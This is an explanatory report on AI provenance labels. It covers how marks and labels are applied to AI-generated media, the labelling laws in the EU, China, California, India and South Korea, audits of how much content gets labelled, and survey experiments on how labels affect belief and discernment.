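# How AI provenance labels affect user trust and the behaviour of deceptive actors

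## What is a provenance label, and what do the new laws require?

A provenance label is a notice, visible to ordinary viewers, about how a piece of content was made. It usually reads "AI-generated" or similar and appears beside or beneath a social media post. Large platforms introduced these labels from about 2023, when software that turns a written request into a picture, voice or video had become cheap and its output was getting hard to tell from a recording. Governments followed, and the European Union, China, California, India and South Korea now all have some kind of labelling mandate, meaning a law or platform rule requiring AI-made content to carry a mark or label.

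The theory behind these mandates is that people who know where content came from are harder to deceive. Whether that is true depends partly on what a label can establish, and the same label on two videos can rest on quite different evidence.

### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to make a twenty-second clip of a real town's mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe to drink, although the mayor never gave such a speech.

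The company that runs the generator can add a mark to the file, before the user receives it, that software can read but viewers do not see. One kind is metadata, descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture and sound. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so a group of technology and media companies developed Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA. Under this standard, the company computes a short code from the file's contents, records which tool made the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can then check that the holder of that key signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. Another kind is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can find. Google's version is called SynthID.

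AI generators vary in how they label their output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) inspected 17 files from ten popular generators. Files from Google's Gemini carried metadata, Content Credentials, SynthID and a visible logo, while files from the video company Luma carried only a visible logo.

When the user uploads the clip, the simplest way to label it is to switch on a setting that declares it AI-generated. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all offer one, though X does not require creators to use it and Instagram's requirement does not cover still images. The uploader usually knows how the clip was made, so an honest declaration is good evidence, and it can cover cases that no software would catch. But the label proves only that the account holder made a statement. Someone who wants the town to believe the speech is real has good reason to leave the setting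 off, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording could switch it on.

The platform can also read the metadata and add a label itself. Valid Content Credentials are strong evidence, since forging them would require the company's secret key. But metadata is easily lost. The cultural-sector site Creatives Unite notes in *Roadmap to August* that screenshots and uploads to certain platforms remove it. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found most of the original signals gone, so a clip that moves from one app to another may arrive with no metadata. A platform can therefore infer almost nothing from missing metadata. Even intact credentials describe only the file, not the scene it shows. If someone plays the mayor clip on a screen and films it with a camera that issues credentials, the new file will be correctly signed as a real camera recording.

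A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Designers intend it to survive compression and cropping, and in the same test, the signals used by Google's and OpenAI's verification tools survived the platforms' processing. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or altered the clip. However, a detector generally recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so a platform without the right detector will miss them. This method also can't identify clips from generators that add no watermark.

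If all these fail, the platform can run a classifier, a program trained on many AI-made and genuine clips to score how much a new clip looks like the AI-made ones. It needs no cooperation from the generator or the uploader, so it could catch the mayor clip even if its maker had used an unmarked tool and not disclosed it. YouTube mentions an internal detection system without describing it. That system may be why YouTube labelled the Luma video in the upload test, even though the video had no machine-readable mark.

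A classifier's score is a guess, and how often its flags are correct depends on how common AI-made video is. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of AI-made clips and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If one upload in ten is AI-made, 1,000 uploads produce 90 correct flags and 18 wrong ones. If one in a hundred is, they produce 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so most of the resulting labels are false.

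Some of this detail reaches the viewer. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can indicate which signal prompted a label, and Instagram and TikTok distinguish creators' labels from their own. But Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away, where a person scrolling through a feed is unlikely to look.

### Origin, author and truth

A provenance label gives information only about how a clip was made, but viewers may think it also shows who is behind the clip and whether it is true.

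The label "AI-generated" would be correct for the mayor clip whether a prankster, a rival's campaign or the town's own press office had made it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), machine-readable marks concern the artificial origin of content, not its creator, and companies should not process information about the creator for the purpose of marking.

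The label also doesn't show whether the water is safe. The press office might have used an AI-made mayor to deliver a real warning. A genuine recording of the mayor from a contamination scare ten years ago, reposted as today's news, would badly mislead people but get no AI label. So it matters which belief a study measures. Perceived authenticity is how strongly people believe that the depicted event really happened or the recording is genuine. Perceived accuracy is how strongly they believe the claim is true, in this case that the water is unsafe.

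Provenance labels can be process-based or harm-based. A process-based label describes how content was made without judging whether it misleads, so platforms can use software to apply it to very large amounts of content. However, such labels mark harmless AI-made clips and miss deceptive content made without AI, such as an old recording presented as new. A harm-based label, such as a fact-checker's warning, alerts people that content may mislead, whatever tool produced it. Somebody has to judge each item, which is slow, and publishers will dispute the judgements on political subjects. The new laws mostly require process-based labels, although some use the potential to mislead as a criterion for which content needs one.

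### The EU rules

The main EU provision is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbots to identify themselves and imposes two duties about content, each on a different party.

Providers, the firms that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video it produces. They must also make a means of detection available; under the European Commission's guidelines, marking without detection does not comply. Providers of open-source systems are not exempt. Standard editing and changes that don't alter the substance, such as correcting grammar, cropping a photograph or translating a text, require no mark, but an AI-written summary does. Article 50 also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

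Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system in a professional capacity, must disclose deepfakes. EU law defines a deepfake as AI-made or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented mayor of an invented town would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The test is how the content would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children, elderly people and others whom it might fool more easily, regardless of any intent to deceive. The duty to disclose therefore depends partly on potential harm, but the required notice covers only how the content was made, namely that it was artificially generated or manipulated.

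People must be able to perceive this disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

Deployers must also label AI-made text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must be substantive and include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. A newspaper with a working editorial process can therefore publish AI-written articles without labels. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

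The exemption for personal use has the greatest bearing on deception. The AI Act places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the Commission's earlier *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published in May, did not exempt deepfakes that a person makes publicly available. An activity that brings regular economic gain counts as professional. If a private citizen made the mayor clip, the generator's provider had to mark it, but the AI Act does not require the citizen to label it. If a paid campaign consultant made it, the consultant or the consultant's firm must label it. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the exemption could apply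 to a large share of the people who post AI-made content.

Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. This grace period came from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*. It did not apply to the duty to disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission's official Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

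Firms that want more certainty can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts led the drafting, and the final text came out on 10 June 2026. One half covers how providers mark content, and the other covers how deployers label it, with an optional EU icon. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that signatories commit to two core marks, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other fails. They must also give the public a way to check for these marks, according to the news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the half on marking. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that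 they comply with the law.

These rules don't bind a platform that only distributes other people's content, because the AI Act treats it as neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission only encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels. Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labelling is clearly expected of these platforms but is not a direct legal duty, and their audit found that platforms only partly meet the expectation. The expectation is broader than the AI Act in that it covers realistic fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software.

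### China, California, India and South Korea

China's rules took effect earlier and are broader. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, generation services must add metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2025), they must also add visible labels to output that could mislead the public. Users who publish AI-made content must declare it, with no exemption for private individuals. The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels, or to supply tools for doing so. A user can still obtain a copy without the visible label, provided the service has explained the user's obligations and keeps the logs for at least six months.

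China's rules require platforms to match the wording of a label to the strength of the evidence. If the metadata identifies the mayor clip as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the clip as AI-made, the label must say that it might be. If the platform has only detected traces of generation, the label must say that the clip is suspected of being AI-made. Chinese viewers should therefore be able to tell whether a label is based on metadata or a classifier's guess. EU law does not require labels to make this distinction.

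California's AI Transparency Act applies mainly to generators with more than a million monthly users. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. Large platforms must look for provenance data and show users what they find, and from 2028 camera and phone makers must give users the option to record such data when they take a picture. India changed its rules for internet intermediaries in February 2026, after dropping a proposal to require that visible labels cover at least a tenth of the image. South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates businesses that supply AI products and services, but not the people who use them to make posts.

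| Jurisdiction | Start | Maker of the AI system | Person or firm that publishes | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | Machine-readable mark and means of detection | Visible label on deepfakes and some text; personal use exempt | Expectation to label deepfakes, on the largest services |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Metadata, and a visible label where content could mislead | Must declare AI-made content | Must check files and label by strength of evidence |
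| California | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for platforms | Hidden mark, optional visible label, free detection tool | No general duty | Must detect and display provenance data |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Visible label, and metadata where feasible | Must declare synthetic content to large platforms | Large platforms must check declarations and label |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Notice or label on generated output | No duty on ordinary users | No separate duty to label users' posts |

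### The chain of effects that the laws assume

In a press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission said the obligations will help people recognise AI-made content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". This reasoning has four steps. Content that should carry a label does carry one. People notice the label and understand it. They then believe the content less or give its message less weight. Deception becomes less rewarding as a result, so deceptive actors, from scammers to state influence operations, do less of it. The Commission does not state the last step explicitly, but its guidelines give reducing fraud and large-scale manipulation as aims of the law, and the step is necessary if labels are to change what deceivers do as well as what viewers believe.

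The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that half of all deceptive deepfakes carry a label, that half of the people who see a labelled one notice the label, and that those people become half as likely to believe the content. Belief in deceptive deepfakes overall then falls by only an eighth. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that labels on other content don't make unlabelled fakes more credible and that half of deceptive deepfakes are labelled. The maker of the mayor clip could avoid a label by picking a generator that adds no mark and leaving the upload setting off, provided the classifier missed the clip.

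## How much AI-made content is actually labelled?

The half in that calculation was only an illustration. The real figure is the coverage, meaning how much of the content that should carry a label actually does. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the AI-made posts on a platform. Researchers can collect posts and judge by eye which ones AI produced, or they can upload AI-made files and see whether a label appears. Rijsbosch and colleagues did both in August and September 2026, shortly after Article 50 began to apply.

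### Labels on posts that people find by searching

At the end of August the team searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from fresh accounts, using the same 20 keywords on each. Fifteen keywords covered topics where deception could harm the public, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump". The other five were about AI itself, such as "madewithai" and "deepfake". The searches yielded 10,722 usable posts containing an image or video. The team randomly sampled 500 of these, taking 100 risk-keyword posts and 25 AI-keyword posts from each platform.

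Three of the researchers annotated the sample, and at least two of them judged each post. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they could see clear signs of it. They then used the European Commission's definition to decide whether it was also a deepfake, taking the position of a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed. They classed 177 posts as generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. The rest were mostly infographics and illustrations, or scenes that did not look real or could not have happened.

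Searches for the risk keywords found 43 of the deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. The annotators found fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians. Among all the deepfakes with a known view count, the median was 160,000 views.

Labels were much more common on AI-made posts found through the AI keywords. People who write "madewithai" in a caption have already chosen to disclose, so they may be more likely to switch on the label and less likely to strip marks from the file. The platforms' software may also use the caption to help identify AI-made posts. The data cannot separate these explanations, but under any of them, the higher rate is a poor guide to how often posts are labelled when the people posting them don't mention AI.

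The 33% figure is rough. If the 43 deepfakes were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The judgements are also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on whether a post was a deepfake 84% of the time before discussion. Because the annotators required clear signs of AI, they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which could bias the figure in either direction. Five posts in which they found no clear signs did carry a platform's AI label, so some of the missed fakes had labels, but both the annotators and the platform may have missed others. Platforms also delete or demote some deepfakes instead of labelling them, and a search cannot find the deleted ones.

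### How a marked file ends up without a label

The upload test avoids most of this guesswork because the team knew every file was AI-made. They used ten popular tools to make photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down the street, posted the 17 files, and checked each post for a label after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in all. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

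| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 33% | 82% |

The two keyword columns include all 10,722 posts, whether or not AI made them, so they do not measure how much AI-made content is labelled. X's 1% could mean that X labels little or that the searches found little AI-made content there.

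The platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, excluding Luma's two unmarked files, so about a third of the marked uploads got no label. Only Gemini's files got a label on every platform. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files and X labelled neither of Adobe's, although all four had valid Content Credentials.

Labelling problems can start with the tool that makes the file. IPTC, commenting on a similar test from March 2026, explains that Meta AI wrote its notice into ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside Content Credentials. OpenAI and Google also used different versions of that standard.

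The file then has to reach the platform with its metadata intact, and a user can accidentally remove the metadata, for instance by converting the file to another format or exporting it from editing software.

Next, the platform's software has to check for the right data. In March, according to IPTC, Instagram seemed to check photo metadata but not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could read only OpenAI's version of the credentials. Instagram could therefore fail to detect an image from Google's generator even if its credentials were complete.

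A platform may find the mark but not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. When a label is displayed, it may appear only in the description.

Platforms usually strip the original marks from AI-made content, so someone who downloads a copy and reposts it elsewhere is often posting it without them. In the 2026 test, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files. When the Washington Post tested platforms in 2025, none kept the Content Credentials on its video, according to the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms involving AI.

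All of these failures can happen without a deceptive user, and most look fixable. IPTC recommends that every generator write its notice in both formats, which would help platforms that read only one.

### Has coverage improved?

Indicator ran two earlier upload tests. In October 2025 it published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators. In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, all better than in October, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

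Instagram had apparently changed something by September, when it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with the same three companies' tools. Five is a small sample, but if Instagram were still labelling only one file in seven, it would almost never label all five by chance. But YouTube, which labelled everything from OpenAI in Indicator's March test, missed the one OpenAI video in September.

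Audits of posts already in circulation are harder to compare. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, examined the top search results for hashtags such as #trump and #health in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About half of the AI-made posts on TikTok, and 3 of 13 on Instagram, had a label or a disclosure in the caption. In December 2025, AI Forensics published *Agentic AI Accounts*, which followed TikTok accounts that post only AI-made material. Of about 25,000 posts, 55% had no disclosure of any kind.

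The clearest change since then is that platforms now apply more of the labels. In June 2025 creators had applied all but one of the labels that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok. In the December study, TikTok had labelled 1.4% of the posts. By August 2026 creators had applied only about 40% of the labels on TikTok and Instagram, and the platforms had applied the rest. This should make coverage less dependent on creators, who are unreliable. Of 379 creators in the December study, 38 labelled everything, 112 labelled nothing and the others labelled only some posts.

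It is less clear whether people searching for news now see labels on a larger share of the fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 58% of the AI-made or 3D-rendered posts in their annotated sample had a label or a visible disclosure in the picture, a higher rate than in earlier audits. But a fifth of their sample came from AI keywords, which Stanusch and colleagues deliberately avoided. For posts from the risk keywords, the rate ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, no better than the June 2025 figure for TikTok. However, hashtags in captions were counted in the TikTok figure but not in the newer ones.

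Platforms disagree about what needs a label. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds had rules that mentioned AI-made content, and the rest relied on their general content rules. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that only 18 of the 40 had measures for labelling it. TikTok requires someone who posts a photorealistic AI image of a flooded street to disclose it, with either the label or a clear caption. Instagram and X do not require disclosure for such an image, although X bans some kinds of deceptive synthetic media.

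### China's first ten months

Chinese platforms have less discretion, since they must act on metadata, uploaders' declarations and any traces of AI generation they detect. The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), a research group, reviewed the first ten months of this system in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026).

Platforms still left a good deal of AI-made content unlabelled. In February 2026, a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a large social app also known as Xiaohongshu. In early June, after a further enforcement campaign had started, OCPL still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. These spot checks show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

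A platform that finds no metadata or declaration must rely on classifiers and human reviewers. Rednote alone receives more than 9 million posts a day. Classifiers also struggle with content that is only partly AI-made. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% when AI had altered only part of a real one. European audits point to a similar weakness. In the June 2025 sample from TikTok, 53% of wholly AI-made posts had a label or disclosure, compared with 17% of posts that mixed AI and ordinary footage. A real street scene with an added explosion is harder to catch than a wholly synthetic one, and may well deceive people better.

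Platforms also labelled human work as AI-made. Users of Rednote and Weibo complained that the platforms had flagged text they wrote themselves, and digital artists found "may contain AI" on their own drawings. ChinaTalk's *Prove You're Human* describes an illustrator, known as Shuixing, whose commissioned work received this label on Rednote. Neither the software nor the human reviewers could determine whether Shuixing had used AI, so Shuixing made a bet with another illustrator and drew live on camera to prove that the work was human-made. Outside social media, the OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work, Causing Academic and Personal Harm* (2026) reports that Chinese students faced academic penalties after detectors mistook their own writing for AI output.

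A platform can catch more AI-made posts by flagging on weaker evidence, but it will then also flag more human work. China's mandatory technical standard specifies details such as the size of a visible label but sets no minimum accuracy for detection, so each platform decides how much evidence to require. OCPL argues that missing AI-made posts and wrongly flagging human work make each other worse, because people whose own work gets flagged look for ways to evade the detector.

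The authorities have relied on repeated campaigns to keep up the pressure:

- Between April and June 2025, before the labelling measures took effect, regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and had over 960,000 items removed, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).
- A campaign aimed at unlabelled AI content penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, TechNode (2026) reported in February.
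- In about a month to late March 2026, six large platforms removed 37,000 videos and added labels to more than 600,000, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). These totals include staged scenes and disguised marketing as well as AI.
- A nationwide campaign against harmful AI content hit 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, as OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) recorded in September. Its targets included violent material and content that endangers children, whether labelled or not.

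Regulators have also acted against toolmakers. In April 2026, they penalised those responsible for three ByteDance services that had not properly implemented labelling, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). In May, they told platforms to require content labelling before anyone can post a short video, according to China Daily's *每日一词* (2026).

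These totals show effort but not coverage, because nobody has published the number of posts that should have had a label. They are also small compared with the amount of new material. According to OCPL, more than 130 million videos are uploaded across the Chinese internet each day, so the 960,000 items removed over two months in 2025 would equal less than 1% of one day's uploads. The 600,000 added labels are perhaps the most informative figure, because they mean that a very large number of videos had been circulating without a required label six months after the measures took effect.

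### Why the average says little about deception

Even an accurate figure for average coverage does not show how many deceptive posts are labelled. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 realistic AI-made posts, of which deceptive actors made 50, and 60% of the other 950 are labelled. Average coverage is 57% if none of the deceptive posts is labelled and 62% if all of them are. An auditor who found 57% one year and 62% the next could not tell whether the platform had started labelling every deceptive post or had only labelled slightly more of the other posts.

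Deceptive posts are probably labelled much less often than the average AI-made post. Most labels depend on the uploader declaring the use of AI or on marks in the file, and a deceptive actor, like the maker of the mayor clip, can skip the declaration and avoid or remove the marks. YouTube's internal detector could still catch such a post, but YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds because its results are less certain than a mark in the file. The upload tests don't capture any of this behaviour, since the researchers posted their files unaltered and left any labels in place.

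Audits of circulating posts come closer, but they do not sort posts by intent. A deepfake in the legal sense may be a joke by someone who would happily have labelled it. Annotators are also most likely to mistake the best-made deceptions for real footage, which leaves those posts out of the count. One analysis of X, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, looked at posts to which other users had attached corrective notes. Of those notes, 11% referred to AI generation, while only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. The analysis measured captions rather than labels, and as late as January 2026 a UK parliamentary briefing found that X had no specific labelling measures for AI content. Still, the gap suggests that disclosure is rare among the posts that mislead people.

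Stanusch and colleagues traced a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast. A YouTube channel that specialises in AI-made explosions posted it with a visible notice and a disclosure in the description. Somebody then reposted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran. Coverage across the two posts was 50%, but the post that presented the explosion as real had no label.

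## Do labels change whether people believe what they are attached to?

The laws are based on the assumption that people who read a label on a deceptive post will believe the post less. This is correct for misleading AI-made images, although the effect is small. But labels also lower belief in true posts, so it is much less clear that they help people tell true posts from false ones.

### Labels on misleading images

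*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-made and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

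The first experiment compared images carrying one of four banners with images carrying none. "AI-Generated" described how the image was made, "Artificial" and "Manipulated" described it as altered, and "False" said that independent fact-checkers had reviewed it. The second experiment used labels with a process-based part, a harm-based part, or both. The process-based part described the image either as generated with AI or, more vaguely, as edited or digitally altered. The harm-based part warned that the image could mislead people. Some participants saw one part alone and others saw a combination, to measure what a warning adds to a statement of origin.

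Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, the label combining "generated using AI" with the warning lowered it by 0.34. If belief follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 SD moves a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and one of 0.34 SD to about the 37th.

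The difference between 0.14 and 0.34 overstates the warning's added effect, because the two figures come from different experiments with different wording and partly different images. The second experiment's results imply that its AI-only label lowered belief by about 0.23 SD, so the warning added about 0.1 SD.

The labels had a weaker effect on people's stated willingness to share. Averaged over all the labels, it fell by 0.15 SD in the first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second. The plain "AI-Generated" label lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.07 SD, neither distinguishable from zero. People may share a picture because it is funny or striking, whether or not they believe it. Stated intentions may also differ from what people do on a real platform.

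The experiments could not show whether labels improve judgement, because every image in them was misleading and disbelief was always the right answer. A participant who looked at the label and thought carefully about the claim would get the same score as one who assumed that anything made with AI is false, so a label that made people disbelieve everything would have appeared to work. Experiments would need to include true posts as well to distinguish better judgement from blanket disbelief.

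Researchers who include both true and false items can calculate discernment, which is average belief in the true items minus average belief in the false ones. A label raises discernment if it lowers belief in false items more than in true ones, and reduces it if belief in true items falls more. If belief in both falls by the same amount, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

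### True claims with AI-made images

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested both kinds of claim on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant saw 24 posts and answered yes or no to whether the claim in each was true. Half the claims were true and half were false. Within each group, half the claims had an AI-made image and half a human-made one. For example, one true claim with an AI-made image was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*.

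One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made image and on nothing else. For another group, one-third of the images in each category were mislabelled, so some AI-made images had no label and some human-made ones were labelled "AI-Generated".

The team reports its main results as odds ratios, which imply roughly the following rates of belief for a typical participant and post.

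| Claim and image | No labels | Correct labels | A third mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI-made image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

The main test compared the group without labels to the other two groups combined. Labels lowered belief in claims with AI-made images, whether the claims were false (z = 3.5, meaning that the difference was 3.5 times its standard error) or true (z = 4.2). They raised belief in false claims with human-made images (z = 3.2), even though most of those posts had no label. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not measurably change (z = 0.3).

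Labels only modestly improved participants' ability to reject false posts with AI-made images, however the benefit is calculated. Across all such posts, participants correctly rejected 84.9% of those with a label and 82.1% of those without.

Discernment for posts with AI-made images was 45 − 16 = 29 percentage points without labels and 37 − 12 = 25 points with correct ones. For posts with human-made images, it fell from 7 points to 5. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a related measure, sensitivity, which also fell, from 0.47 to 0.41, but this drop is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The study is therefore good evidence that labels did not improve discernment, but weak evidence that they reduced it.

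The label seems to have affected belief in true and false claims similarly. It cut the odds that a participant believed a claim by roughly 30% in both cases. Belief in true claims fell by more percentage points mainly because more people believed them to begin with.

The results fit the explanation that people simply treat a label as a sign that the claim is false. The team had proposed this before the survey, along with two other possibilities, that labels make people think harder about every post or only about labelled posts. Labels did not change how confident participants felt in their answers.

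Mislabelling removed most of the benefit. In the third group, belief in false claims with AI-made images was about 16%, no lower than in the group without labels. Two-thirds of the AI-made images in the third group had a label, slightly more than the 61% that platforms labelled in the upload test of September 2026. Participants were poor at noticing the errors. When asked afterwards, 72% of the third group thought they had seen unlabelled AI-made images, but 67% of the second group thought so too, even though they had seen none.

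The study provides little evidence on human-made images with a false label, because each participant in the third group saw only four of them. Two other experiments suggest that people follow the label even when it is wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that when a face's label conflicted with its actual source, reactions depended on the label. Altay and Gilardi (discussed below) found that an AI label reduced the credibility of human-written headlines about as much as that of AI-written ones.

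Labels may reduce belief in true posts less outside the survey, for two reasons. First, the team asked participants to look for false claims, and they disbelieved most of the true ones even without labels, so they were unusually suspicious. Second, real posts that pair a true claim with a realistic AI-made image seem to be rare. The team could not find enough of them, so it made them by rewriting the captions of false posts. Few news organisations publish such images today, although more may do so as the technology becomes common.

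### Can a label make false posts more credible?

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official debunking site had corrected. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice at the top that asked for the reader's attention and said the content had been detected as AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

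The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised the credibility of false ones. The rise was about 0.7 points on the most natural reading of the published coefficients (0.209 and −0.922). Discernment would then have fallen by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, far more than in any other experiment discussed here.

The difference between the notices' effects on true and false posts is unlikely to be due to chance. The software assigned the notices at random, and the difference is very large relative to its margin of error. It also remained when Lin and Zhang controlled for prior knowledge and for differences between the posts.

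The result may not generalise to other false posts, because only four of the eight posts tested were false. More participants would make the estimate for those four more precise, but would not show whether it holds for others. If one or two of them happened to sound more authoritative with a notice about AI, that could account for much of the result. The check for differences between posts helps little, since it has hardly any power with eight items. It also allows only for some posts being more credible than others overall, not for the notice affecting some posts differently.

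The way the posts were chosen is another problem. In a pretest, Lin and Zhang kept accurate posts only if they scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts only if they scored between 1.5 and 2.5. This left the accurate posts more room to fall and the false ones more room to rise. If the notice made participants less sure of themselves and they moved their answers towards the middle of the scale, this crossover would appear even if nobody trusted AI more.

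Lin and Zhang's explanation is that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps false posts that look factual, and that Chinese public discourse encourages a favourable view of AI. Some of the data support this. Among posts about food safety, the boost to false posts was smaller for people with more negative attitudes to AI. But for posts about disease prevention, attitudes made no detectable difference, and the experiment included no participants from other countries for comparison.

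The drop for accurate posts agrees with the other research and is probably real. The experiment needs to be repeated with dozens of posts, including false ones that readers find believable, before anyone treats the rise for false posts as a general effect of disclosure.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) offers the best-tested explanation of why a label about origin would make a true statement less believable. In the first study, nearly 2,000 Americans read 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, participants saw either a human-written headline or one written by ChatGPT, with or without a label.

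An AI label lowered a headline's ratings by about the same amount whether the headline was true or false. The average drop was 2.66 percentage points of the rating scale, taking accuracy and willingness to share together. A label saying "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

The second study, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, looked for the reason. Some participants saw the label without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions:

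- AI had improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article.
- AI had written a first draft from sources that a journalist supplied.
- AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

The label had no detectable effect when it came with either of the first two definitions. It lowered ratings about as much with the third definition as with none. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an unexplained label assume full automation. Answers to a direct question mostly support this conclusion. Of the meanings offered, participants were most inclined to accept that AI had written the whole article and least inclined to accept that it had chosen the topic, so they probably imagine a machine writing without supervision on a subject that somebody else picked.

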